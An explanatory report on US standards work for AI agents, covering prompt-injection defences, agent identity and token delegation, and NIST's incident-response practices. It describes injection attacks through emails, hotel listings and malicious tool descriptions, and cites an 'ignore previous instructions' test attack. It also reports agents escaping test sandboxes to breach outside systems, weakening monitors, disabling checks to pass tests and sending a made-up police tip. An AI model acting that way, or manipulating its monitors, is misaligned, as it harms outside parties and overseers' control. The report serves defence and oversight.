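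One defense is to use two models. The first receives only the employee's request and writes a fixed plan: find the receipts, extract the amount, date and supplier from each, and create a claim. The second reads the receipts but has no tools and can return only those three values. Ordinary software carries out the plan and labels each value as coming from outside. A rule can then let an outside value fill in the "amount" field but never determine where the money goes. The attacker can still lie about the price of the hotel, but a fake bill could also deceive a human clerk, and companies already have ways to look for expense fraud.

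NIST left AC-4 off its list of candidate controls for predictive AI, although it warned that the list was incomplete. The omission is understandable for a model that only produces a score, but it would be a serious gap in an overlay for agents.

Event logging (AU-2) carries over to agents, but the control lets the organisation decide which events to record, and a company using an agent has to choose them with more care. An ordinary log might record that the agent filed a claim at 10:42. To investigate a hijacking, the company also needs to know which messages the agent had just read and exactly what it entered in the form. An overlay could specify these events. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, several organisations told NIST that logging standards for agents were underdeveloped, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the software company Splunk.

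In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that the system receiving an agent's request should write the log, since agents have weakened their own monitors in the past. In this example, the mail server and the expense system would each keep a log that the agent can't edit. The company using the agent shouldn't accept the agent's own explanation of what it did without checking it. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the advice is sound. These logs won't contain the model's prompts, so the company also needs the scaffold's records.

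Input validation (SI-10) is the control that fits agents worst. Programmers use it to reject data without the expected form, such as a date with letters in it. It still works on the finished expense claim, where the expense system can require the amount to be a number, the date to fall within the trip and the currency to be one the company uses.

Input validation doesn't work on the email, which can be any text. "Please add the attached hotel bill to the Denver claim" could come from a helpful colleague or a thief. To validate the request, the company would have to establish who sent it and whether that person had the authority to make it, and an attacker may control even a genuine colleague's account. An enhancement, SI-10(5), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, but receipts come from hotels and restaurants the company has never dealt with.

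In its outline for predictive AI, NIST suggests that software should parse incoming data for system commands, much as it detects SQL injection. This is reasonable for a model that reads sensor data, but looks doubtful for NIST's other example, a system that reads job applicants' résumés. It can't protect the expense agent, because an instruction in English has no special syntax to look for. According to the news aggregator daily.dev, the Computing Research Association and its Computing Community Consortium asked NIST to reconsider input sanitisation for agents.

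The closest substitute is a filter that uses a model to look for injections. *PromptArmor* (2025) tests such a filter on AgentDojo, whose four standard attacks include one that begins by telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. A filter can learn to spot such phrases, but attackers can use other wording.

Even an accurate filter would raise many false alarms, since hostile emails are rare. Suppose it misses 1% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If the agent reads 10,000 emails and ten are hostile, the filter will flag about ten attacks and 100 harmless messages, so ten out of every eleven alarms will be false. The filter may still be worth having, but the company shouldn't count it as traditional input validation, because it guesses what a message means instead of checking it against a rule.

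The last safeguard is human approval of payments. Most companies already want a manager to approve expense claims, so this control carries over with little change. But a hijacked agent can write a convincing summary, so the manager should see the original bill and the amount and payee recorded in the expense system.

A company will probably want to require approval only for larger claims. Docusign's example for NIST was a million-dollar contract renewal with no checkpoint, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. The company also needs to limit the total that the agent can claim without approval. Otherwise, if claims under $50 need no approval, twenty false claims for $49 would cost the company $980.

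Splitting the work among several agents, as in NIST's scenario, doesn't necessarily make it safer. If the agent that reads receipts passes a free-text note to the agent that checks them, the note can include the attacker's instructions. Passing only an amount, a date and a supplier's name prevents most of this, but the name is still text, so the company should match it against a list or limit what the next agent can do with it.

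### What system-level defences cost

Researchers measure the downside of a defence by how much it reduces utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. They have proposed many defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 papers on defences against prompt injection.

*AgentArmor* (2025) describes a system-level defence, one that controls the agent through the software around the model. The defence analyses the record of an agent's run as if it were a computer program, looking for signs of prompt injection. Agents completed 72% of tasks on AgentDojo with this defence, compared with 73% without it. Four simpler measures, including repeating the user's request and marking off untrusted text, generally did not achieve a low attack success rate and also made agents less useful.

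If a loss of one percentage point holds up in practice, it is a minor drawback. A company with 1,000 claims a month would have to process about ten more by hand. However, AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, so one point is about one task, and the true loss could easily be several points. The figures also come from the developers of the defence.

The paper also compares AgentArmor with two other system-level defences, Progent and CaMeL. Progent enforces policies on what the agent may do. CaMeL restricts how information flows through the code that a model writes for the task. It is the best-known design in which one model plans and another reads untrusted data. *AgentArmor* acknowledges that CaMeL offers better protection in theory, because AgentArmor's analysis relies on a language model.

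Strict separation limits an agent most when the user wants it to follow instructions in an email. An employee might say, "Split the hotel bill the way the travel office's message explains." A planning model that never sees the message can't work out the steps, and a reading model restricted to returning amounts and dates can't pass the explanation on. The company could write a special rule for messages from the travel office, but each exception gives attackers another account to target.

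Retraining the model can impair its ordinary work even more. *PromptArmor* left defences such as SecAlign out of its comparison because they did badly on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks even without an attack, largely because the training had made the models worse at following instructions. This is a problem for an agent, which has to follow the user's instructions while ignoring the attacker's.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly concludes that system-level controls such as sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, make agents much harder to exploit but slow them down, reduce their flexibility and need careful configuration. Most of the evaluations it reviews cover isolated agents and short tasks. The expense agent would run for months and serve many employees, so a good score on AgentDojo is only modest evidence that a defence would protect it without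 interfering with its work.

### Extend the catalogue or write new requirements?

Most commenters in NIST's consultation preferred to extend existing frameworks. The best engineering reason is that an agent gets most of its power from ordinary systems, where existing controls already apply. A mail server, for example, can reject an agent's request to send mail without any features specific to language models. Organisations also have staff who know the controls and assessors who know how to check them, and a separate rulebook for agents would duplicate many of those controls. Extending the frameworks still allows for new controls, and in its outline, NIST asks reviewers to suggest ones that SP 800-53 lacks.

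*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues for treating agents separately and criticises NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for treating autonomy as a matter of degree. It contends that an agent has a different kind of architecture because it works in a loop and can act on its reasoning without human review. Traditional testing compares a fixed output with a known correct answer, so it cannot reliably validate a system that may take a different series of steps each time.

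Agents can be tested even when their steps vary. The AgentDojo benchmark, for example, scores an agent by its effects, whatever steps it took. But no test can cover every path an agent might take, so an operator also needs limits that apply whichever path the agent takes.

A better argument for new requirements is that a catalogue deals with controls one at a time, while the danger of an agent often lies in a combination of permissions. Reading strangers' email is harmless if the agent can do nothing else. Access to salary records and permission to send mail may each be acceptable too. But an agent with all three can leak the records to anyone who writes to it. An assessor who checks each permission separately could find a good business reason for every one and approve the agent. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* likewise found no single framework that connects autonomy, risks over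 a system's life and enforcement while it runs.

An overlay can cover combinations of actions if it spells them out. Under AC-4, for example, it could require approval before an agent that has read untrusted text sends confidential data outside the organisation. The existing catalogue can express at least some of the new requirements this way. Input validation needs a more basic change, because organisations can't rely on it to keep hostile text away from agents.

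On balance, extending the catalogue looks like the better choice, with new controls where an existing one assumes something that is false for agents. The strongest practical objection is the delay, but operators who can't wait for NIST's volume on agents can at least start with guides from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit with its own catalogue, and use the existing text of SP 800-53 for permissions, logs and approvals. The center has released companion guides for language models, for agents and for the protocol that connects them to tools, according to Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*. It wrote the guides with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, so a buyer should check whether the advice favours those companies' products.

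## Identity, permission and common protocols for agents

Least privilege and event logging only work if a system can identify who is making each request. Agents make this difficult because they act for people, may call on other agents, and often log in with an employee's password. An organisation needs to answer four questions about any agent it runs.

| Question | Technical name | What provides the answer |
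|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Identification and authentication | A name of its own, and a cryptographic key or certificate that proves it |
| For whom does it act? | Delegation | A link between the agent and the person who gave it the task |
| What may it do? | Authorization | Rules that the receiving system checks before it carries out a request |
| Who can prove afterwards what it did? | Auditing and non-repudiation | Records that the agent can't alter and that nobody involved can plausibly deny |

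Many companies can't yet answer even the second question. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team found multiple agents that held individual users' credentials but took requests from any authorised user on the internal network. A colleague could therefore act with someone else's access. The testers could often also extract the credentials and use them outside the agent.

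Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent doing a job for the business, such as sorting all customers' support tickets, should run under its own identity. An agent doing a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs show both names. This is one practitioner's opinion, but NIST has reached much the same position.

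### Booking a hotel through two agents

Suppose Ana asks a travel-planning agent to book a room in Lisbon for two nights, at no more than €200 a night. That agent picks a hotel and calls a second agent, which makes the booking on her company's travel portal.

The simplest arrangement is for Ana to give the planner her password, which it passes to the booking agent. The portal then records only that Ana has logged in, so its log doesn't show whether she or an agent took an action, which is the flaw the OpenID Foundation described to CAISI. Both agents can also do everything Ana can do on the portal, including cancelling her other trips and reading her passport details. If she stops trusting one of them, she has to change her password, which also locks out the other.

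A token avoids most of this. It is a small digitally signed record that a program presents instead of a password. The usual standard for issuing tokens is OAuth 2.0, and one of its extensions, token exchange, lets a token name both a user and the program acting for her. The booking would then work as follows:

1. Ana logs in to her company's authorization server, which issues tokens, and approves the request. The planner never sees her password.
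2. The server gives the planner a token for this trip.
3. The planner sends the token back to the server and asks for a narrower one for the booking agent.
4. The server checks that the planner may delegate this task, then issues the new token.
5. The booking agent presents it to the portal, which checks the signature and every field before it books the room.

The second token might contain these fields:

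| Field | Value | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana | The portal knows whose authority the agent is using |
| Acting agent | The booking agent, called by the planner | The log distinguishes Ana from both agents |
| Audience | The travel portal | Ana's email server will refuse the token |
| Permission | One room in Lisbon, two nights, up to €200 a night | The agent can't cancel trips or read passport details |
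| Expiry | Ten minutes | A stolen copy soon stops working |

Each step should reduce the permissions or leave them unchanged. If ∩ means "only what appears in both", the booking agent may do

Ana's permissions ∩ the planner's ∩ the booking agent's ∩ what Ana approved

If company policy lets Ana spend €300 a night, the planner €250 and the booking agent €500, her approval of €200 sets the limit. If her own limit were €150, the server should refuse to issue a token for €200 even though she had approved it.

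This is harder with a long chain of agents. Token exchange lets a token list earlier agents, but the receiving system bases its decision only on the user and the current agent. It therefore relies on the authorization server to have narrowed the permissions correctly at each step, which is especially difficult if the agents belong to different companies with different servers. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes delegation through several agents as an open question and tells companies that depend on it to "expect to pioneer".

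The way a token is set up can also undo the benefit of its short life. Thakker warns that agents sometimes hold a refresh token, which can obtain new tokens after the old one expires, so a thief who copies both has long-lived access. Many tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) requires the agent to sign each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

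### Why a valid token doesn't stop a hijacking

None of these measures stops an attacker who can influence the legitimate agent. Suppose the owner of a bad hotel hides instructions in its online description telling agents to choose it over all others. The planner follows them and has the booking agent reserve a €200 room, although better hotels nearby cost €90. The token is genuine and the price is within the limit, so the portal accepts the booking.

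Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. The log makes the misuse harder to detect because it correctly records that Ana's agent booked a room on her authority. Six national cyber agencies warned about this in guidance published in May 2026. When an agent with too many permissions acts under a trusted identity, they wrote, the system's audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection" (quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*).

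The token does limit the damage. The attacker can misdirect at most €400, whereas an agent with Ana's password could have given away her passport details or booked rooms for a month. A company can reduce the risk further with a policy engine, ordinary software that checks each tool call before it runs. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who recommend refusing every tool call that no rule explicitly permits. For example, the company could permit bookings only at hotels on an approved list. But if employees can stay anywhere, no simple rule will separate the bad hotel from a good one.

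Ana could approve the final choice herself, but she may stop paying attention if the agents ask her about every step. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one to make them stop. NIST points to approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the requests. Ana would approve the whole trip plan once, and the agents would ask her again only if they needed to depart from it. She would still have to notice that the plan contained the wrong hotel.

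### The NCCoE concept paper

NIST's main work on these problems is at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products to show how organisations can apply standards. In February 2026, the NCCoE proposed a project on agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) sets out what the project might cover, with comments due by 2 April. Its questions complement CAISI's broader request for information.

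The paper's five areas of interest are identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data come from. It covers agents that a company runs on its own systems. Its three possible examples are office assistants, agents that analyse security information, and agents that write and release software. Like CAISI's request, it excludes plain chatbots and systems that only look up documents.

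The paper also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. Ana's planner and booking agent would fall within its scope if her company ran both, but a booking agent from an unfamiliar website would not. This limit makes the project more manageable, because a company can require its own agents to register and can read their logs, but it postpones the hardest case, in which a hotel must decide whether to trust an agent it has never encountered.

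Booth and colleagues list six standards or specifications that the project might use.

| Standard | What it does | Possible use in Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects models to tools and data | Lets the planner search for hotels |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 | Issues and protects access tokens | Gives each agent limited permissions |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms a user's identity, using OAuth | Shows that Ana approved the request |
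| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | Proves that the caller really is the planner |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Removes the planner everywhere when the company retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from attributes of users and resources | Applies different limits to different staff and trips |

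Almost all of these predate today's agents, which fits the project's aim of applying existing identity standards. The list includes no protocol designed specifically for agents to call one another, although the project invited suggestions.

The paper's questions fall into six groups: general questions about how organisations use agents, then identification, authentication, authorization, auditing, and prompt injection. Several point to gaps in existing standards. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. They also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A token that proves the planner is allowed to book a room doesn't show why it chose that hotel.

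Another question concerns information that becomes sensitive only when an agent combines it. An employee might have permission to read the travel calendar, the list of visitors and the legal team's room bookings. Together, these records could reveal that the company is about to buy a competitor. Each of the agent's requests would be allowed, because access checks apply to one document at a time.

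Booth and colleagues' paper is about identity, but they also ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit its effects. Identity standards can contribute much more to limiting the effects than to prevention. They can restrict a hijacked agent's access, help investigators trace its actions, and let the company cut it off quickly.

### What has followed since April

The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. As with the responses to CAISI, many probably came from companies with products to sell. One of them, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), came from SpruceID, which develops digital identity wallets.

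NIST used the responses in its August blog post, which concludes that companies are repeating old mistakes. They share passwords with agents, give them keys that never expire, and grant them far more access than they need. Developers also run agents under their own accounts on their own computers, so the agents can impersonate them. The post's advice is sound, but most of it would have applied equally to ordinary software ten years ago. That supports the commenters who told CAISI that established security principles still apply to agents.

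In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. According to the FedScoop opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, the NCCoE also outlined that month a demonstration of how to identify and authorise agents that develop and release software. The demonstration corresponds to the third example in the concept paper.

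On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own identity and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. An agent's own decisions should not affect its permissions, and it should be unable to change the log of its actions. The principles cover consumers as well as companies, so NIST has widened its ambitions since February.

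NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for both companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announced a summary of the comments and said that the centre would take feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. There was still no demonstration, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme note for a talk on 10 November, called the project "planned". Nine months after the concept paper, the NCCoE had produced useful advice but no evidence of how well its recommended standards work together.

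### The AI Agent Standards Initiative and the protocols

The identity project is part of a wider programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, and writes voluntary guidelines to inform the work of industry. It also promotes US leadership on agents in international standards bodies.
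- **Community-led protocols.** NIST works with developers to remove barriers to protocols that let agents from different companies work together. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, invests in the development and security of open-source software, including agent protocols.
- **Research.** NIST studies how to identify agents securely, and develops security tests to inform protocol designers and help consumers compare products.

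The initiative is voluntary and imposes no duties on anyone. Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* therefore goes too far when it claims that the initiative turns agent risk into a matter of regulatory compliance. Its statement that NIST intends to coordinate rather than mandate is more plausible.

NIST is joining work on common protocols that companies had already begun. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 so that developers could connect a model to different tools in the same way. A program called an MCP server describes its tools to the agent, which can then call them. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025, which lets agents advertise what they can do and pass tasks to one another. In Ana's case, the planner could use MCP to search for hotels and A2A to pass the booking to the second agent. Both companies have since donated their protocols to the Linux Foundation,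 a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. MCP belongs to its Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded in December 2025.

The OpenID Foundation maintains the identity standard OpenID Connect. Its community group on AI published a white paper in October 2025, and a subgroup now catalogues the threats that arise when agents use existing login systems. The foundation told CAISI that users and agents expect more detailed control over access than most of these systems provide. Another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, published version 1.0 of its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, in March 2026, seven months before NIST's principles.

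The protocols also change quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version as a break with earlier ones. MCP became stateless, so a server no longer has to store session state and any copy of the server can handle a request. Direct discovery replaced the opening exchange between agent and server. If the NCCoE had quickly built a demonstration around the February version, it might have had to rebuild part of it within six months.

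### What a government body can add

NIST can still do several things that companies have little reason to do for one another. One is to bring competitors, customers and researchers together to discuss a shared problem. Companies will be suspicious of a rival that invites them to adopt its design, but they have less reason to distrust NIST because it has no design to sell.

A gap analysis lists what users need, matches each need to an existing standard, and shows what is missing. NIST's August post contains the material for one. OAuth and SPIFFE already cover basic permissions and identity. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests can express limits as precise as "one room, two nights, €200". Transaction Tokens, which would preserve limits along a chain of agents, are still being developed. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, has only begun to consider how to link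 a consumer's agent to its user. Such an analysis could keep committees from duplicating OAuth while consumers continue to share passwords with their agents.

A reference implementation is a working example that others can copy. The NCCoE's planned guide would include designs, build details and lessons from its laboratory. It could reveal problems that don't show up in the separate specifications, such as one vendor's server putting the agent's name in a field that another vendor's portal ignores. NIST says that naming a product in its guides is not an endorsement, but customers may see it as one, so the choice of partners matters.

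NIST staff can also take part in the committees that write standards, where they have to persuade other members with evidence and can't impose a design. If the laboratory finds that agents lose their permission limits when one calls another, NIST can show the committee how to reproduce the fault and propose a correction.

### The case for interoperability and the worries about it

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* makes a mainly economic argument that without reliable agents that can work with one another and with outside services, innovators may face a fragmented market and slow adoption. The arithmetic supports this. If 20 kinds of agent need to work with 50 services and each pair needs its own connector, developers must write 20 × 50 = 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each kind of agent and each service needs only one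 connector, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70.

Common protocols could also improve security. Specialists can examine one widely used login method more thoroughly than many improvised ones, and investigators can follow an agent across several systems if it has the same identifier in all the logs. Customers can more easily leave a vendor with poor security if its replacement uses the same protocol.

However, a protocol that makes it easy to add tools also makes it easy to give one agent confidential data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out, a combination that the Amazon and SANS specialists also warn against. If a company connects an agent to five sources of outside text, five stores of confidential data and five ways to send messages, those 15 connections create 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible routes for a hijacked agent to leak data. The model also reads the tool descriptions from an MCP server,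 so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. MCP lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information, and NIST warns that someone could use this feature to request passwords. The protocol's specification includes a warning against using the feature for sensitive information, but this doesn't prevent such requests.

The other worry is that common standards may entrench large vendors, which can afford to send engineers to every committee and may steer a protocol towards their own products. Open protocols should make it easier to switch between models, but a company could remain locked in by the directory that registers its agents and their permissions. Many vendors are building such registries, according to NIST's August post. A company that had to issue new identities to thousands of agents and rewrite their permissions before moving to a competitor might stay with its vendor,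 even if it could change the underlying model quickly.

These worries are stronger for some standards than for others. Common rules for tokens and logs seem worth having soon, because they help companies restrict agents and hold someone accountable. Common ways to connect tools need more caution, since easy connection is part of the risk. NIST could make its demonstrations more informative by including at least two competing products for each function, then swapping them to see whether the agents keep the same identities and limits. It could also connect a malicious tool and report what the agents were able to leak.

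## Preparing for and learning from agent incidents

Tighter permissions reduce the harm an agent can do, but operators also need a plan for when the restrictions fail. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. This count comes from a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, who estimates that the total is probably over 80. In about half of the incidents, the agent's actions reached an outside party.

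### Agents that left the test

In July, AI agents escaped a restricted test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

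Two accounts link the agents' attack on a real company to a test, but they differ on the motive. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article on the news site BleepingComputer, cites a report that the agents were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve. It adds that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded such behaviour.

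Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the live systems of three organisations, according to The Space Lab's commentary *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice computer to find hidden text. Their instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, according to the Mitiga executive's account in TechRadar. Fifteen outside systems, including one at a security vendor, installed a malicious software package.

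Some incidents affected public bodies. The Mitiga executive's list includes forms at the US State Department and the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Anthropic said one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police and nobody noticed for 72 days.

Such incidents are rare relative to the number of tests. Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, although Lebanon24 reports six, perhaps because the sources counted different things. Even at the lower rate, a developer that carried out a million runs could expect about 21 incidents. The rate also excludes any incidents that Anthropic's search missed.

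A government institute that tests such models takes the same kind of risk. It may want some safeguards removed to see what the model can do, and it has to agree with the developer on who controls the network. The institute and the developer could misunderstand each other, as Anthropic and its partner did.

### When nobody told the agent to do it

On 16 October 2026, NIST published its *Key Practices* for agent incidents with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices* is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", in the words of a CISA statement quoted by The Vanguard USA. The practices may also apply to companies that only use such agents.

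In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on adopting agents. A law firm's commentary in the National Law Review is therefore not quite right to call the October document the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents. The document's coverage of agents that misbehave in the laboratory is new.

The agencies define a control incident as an event involving significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" for defining the agent's task or keeping it under human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

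Suppose a company tests an agent by asking it to speed up a slow database. The agent may read technical manuals online, but it should change nothing except the database. In one run, it opens a web page with a hidden instruction to send the database password to an outside address, and it obeys. This hijacking isn't a control incident, because the agencies count an adversary's order as an instruction. They treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model the same way.

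In another run, no page contains a hostile instruction. The agent needs more computing power, finds an administrator's password left in a file, and uses it to take over a second server. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to do that. It counts even if the company never wrote a rule against using stray passwords, because the definition includes implicit policies. If the password had expired and the login had failed, this would have been a near-miss.

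In both runs, the immediate response is to stop the agent and change the password, but the next steps differ. After the hijacking, investigators can look for whoever wrote the page, and engineers can limit what untrusted text can trigger. After the server takeover, there is no attacker to find. The developer has to examine the task and the model's training, and should worry that other copies of the model will do the same thing unprovoked.

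Older definitions of an AI incident don't capture the second run well. SecurityWeek reported that the working definition at a CISA exercise with more than 50 AI experts covered events that endanger the AI system itself or the systems and information connected to it. Under that definition the AI system is mainly the target, whereas in a control incident it causes the problem. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without a computer break-in, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine in a way its operator didn't allow.

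The BleepingComputer article, which the identity security company BeyondTrust sponsored, objects that instructed and uninstructed actions are hard to tell apart in practice. According to Lebanon24's summary, responders can see which account the agent used and what it did during an incident, but usually not why. This is true, but responders can contain the agent first and classify the event later.

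A more serious problem is that some events don't fit clearly into either category. A hijacked agent might switch off a monitor on its own initiative while carrying out the attacker's order. Anthropic's models had instructions to break into computers, but the computers they broke into were real. The agencies list exploiting "a weakness introduced by human error" among their examples of control incidents, which suggests that they would include such a case, though one could reply that the models only did what they were told.

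The word "significant" also leaves room for disagreement. CAISI had earlier found coding agents that disabled checks to pass tests. One company might report every such case as a control incident, while another might treat them all as ordinary benchmark faults.

### The ten practices

The agencies divide their advice into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
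| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit or shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information with the public |

Much of this is ordinary security work. Operators should give agents minimal access, run them on single-use machines, and let them contact only a short list of addresses through a monitored gateway. A working address list would have kept Anthropic's models away from other people's systems. Senior leaders should also accept the remaining risk before a test or training run begins.

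Other advice reflects how agents differ from ordinary software. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A small mistake in the set-up of an accounting program may never matter, because the program doesn't look for gaps in a firewall, but a capable agent with a difficult task may find the same mistake and use it. Operators should pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring, since switching off the original wouldn't stop a copy that got out.

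Operators should monitor the model, its scaffold, the computer it runs on and the network. They can also plant canaries, decoys that no legitimate task requires, so any contact with one shows that an agent has strayed outside its task. Most of the monitoring has to be automatic because agents issue so many commands. Lebanon24 reports that BeyondTrust's own research found coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 prompts, or about ten per prompt.

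However, an agent's output can manipulate an automatic monitor that reads it, just as an email can manipulate an email assistant. The agencies therefore advise operators to assume that the output may contain attacks on the monitor, and to red-team the monitors as well as the agents. During an investigation, people should verify the important facts. Any model that helps should come from a different family than the model under investigation, because two versions of the same model could easily share a weakness.

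The evidence to keep includes tool calls that the system rejected. A blocked attempt may be the only trace of a near-miss, but it is easy to discard because nothing came of it. The agencies also recommend preserving the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. Without these, a company that has already replaced the model can't find out whether the behaviour would happen again.

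Before restarting the system, operators should rebuild it from verified copies, confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident. They can check the new controls by replaying the agent's recorded actions, but this tests the controls only against a known sequence, so it has the same weakness as testing an agent against old attacks.

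For incidents during training, the agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which must neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Suppose a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it using a stray password. The model could learn not to use stray passwords, or it could learn to use them in ways the monitor doesn't catch. Either would avoid the penalty, and the developer would see fewer alarms in both cases.

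According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the advice draws on NIST's general guide to incidents and on the AI centre's experience running secure tests of frontier models. Members of a NIST-run industry consortium also gave feedback. This is a sensible basis for a first version, but it is expert judgement rather than evidence of a measured reduction in incidents.

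### The May workshop and the revision of SP 800-61

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told NIST to include AI in existing guidance on incident response. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. In an abstract that NIST circulated beforehand (NIST, 2026), one speaker, Robert Saul of Amazon's cloud business, warned that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their incident plans. NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, that autumn.

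Responders can disconnect a laptop infected with a virus, but disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that works through several systems, as the expense-claims agent does. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted responders to contain an agent by cutting off its permissions and credentials.

Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened, since the same model can respond differently to the same email. They then depend on records, but the company that uses the agent may hold only some of them. The model's developer, the cloud provider and the reseller may have the rest, so participants recommended contracts that require suppliers to report incidents and hand over evidence. Records can also contain private information, and the expense agent's would include employees' mail. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response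 Road Map* notes the tension between protecting such information and saving prompts and outputs for investigators.

NIST's main response will be to revise Special Publication 800-61, its guide to handling security incidents. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced one from 2012. It is meant for incident response teams in every kind of organisation but covers only cybersecurity incidents.

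Under the plan, Part A of the guidance would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. An attack on the expense agent through a fake hotel bill would belong in Part A. If the agent misread a genuine bill and claimed ten times the right amount, the incident would belong in Part B because nobody had attacked the agent.

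In the workshop slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) pointed out that AI can play several roles in an incident. It can be the target of an attack, or either side can use it to deceive people, for example to write better phishing emails or to imitate a vulnerable system that traps an attacker.

Part B looks much harder to write because the malfunctions NIST listed in its opening slides are very different from each other. They include invented facts, specification gaming, failures in critical infrastructure, and chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm. A security team knows what to do about an agent with a stolen password, but not necessarily about a user in distress. NIST might do better to begin with harmful actions by agents, because permissions, shutdown and logs are relevant in nearly every such case.

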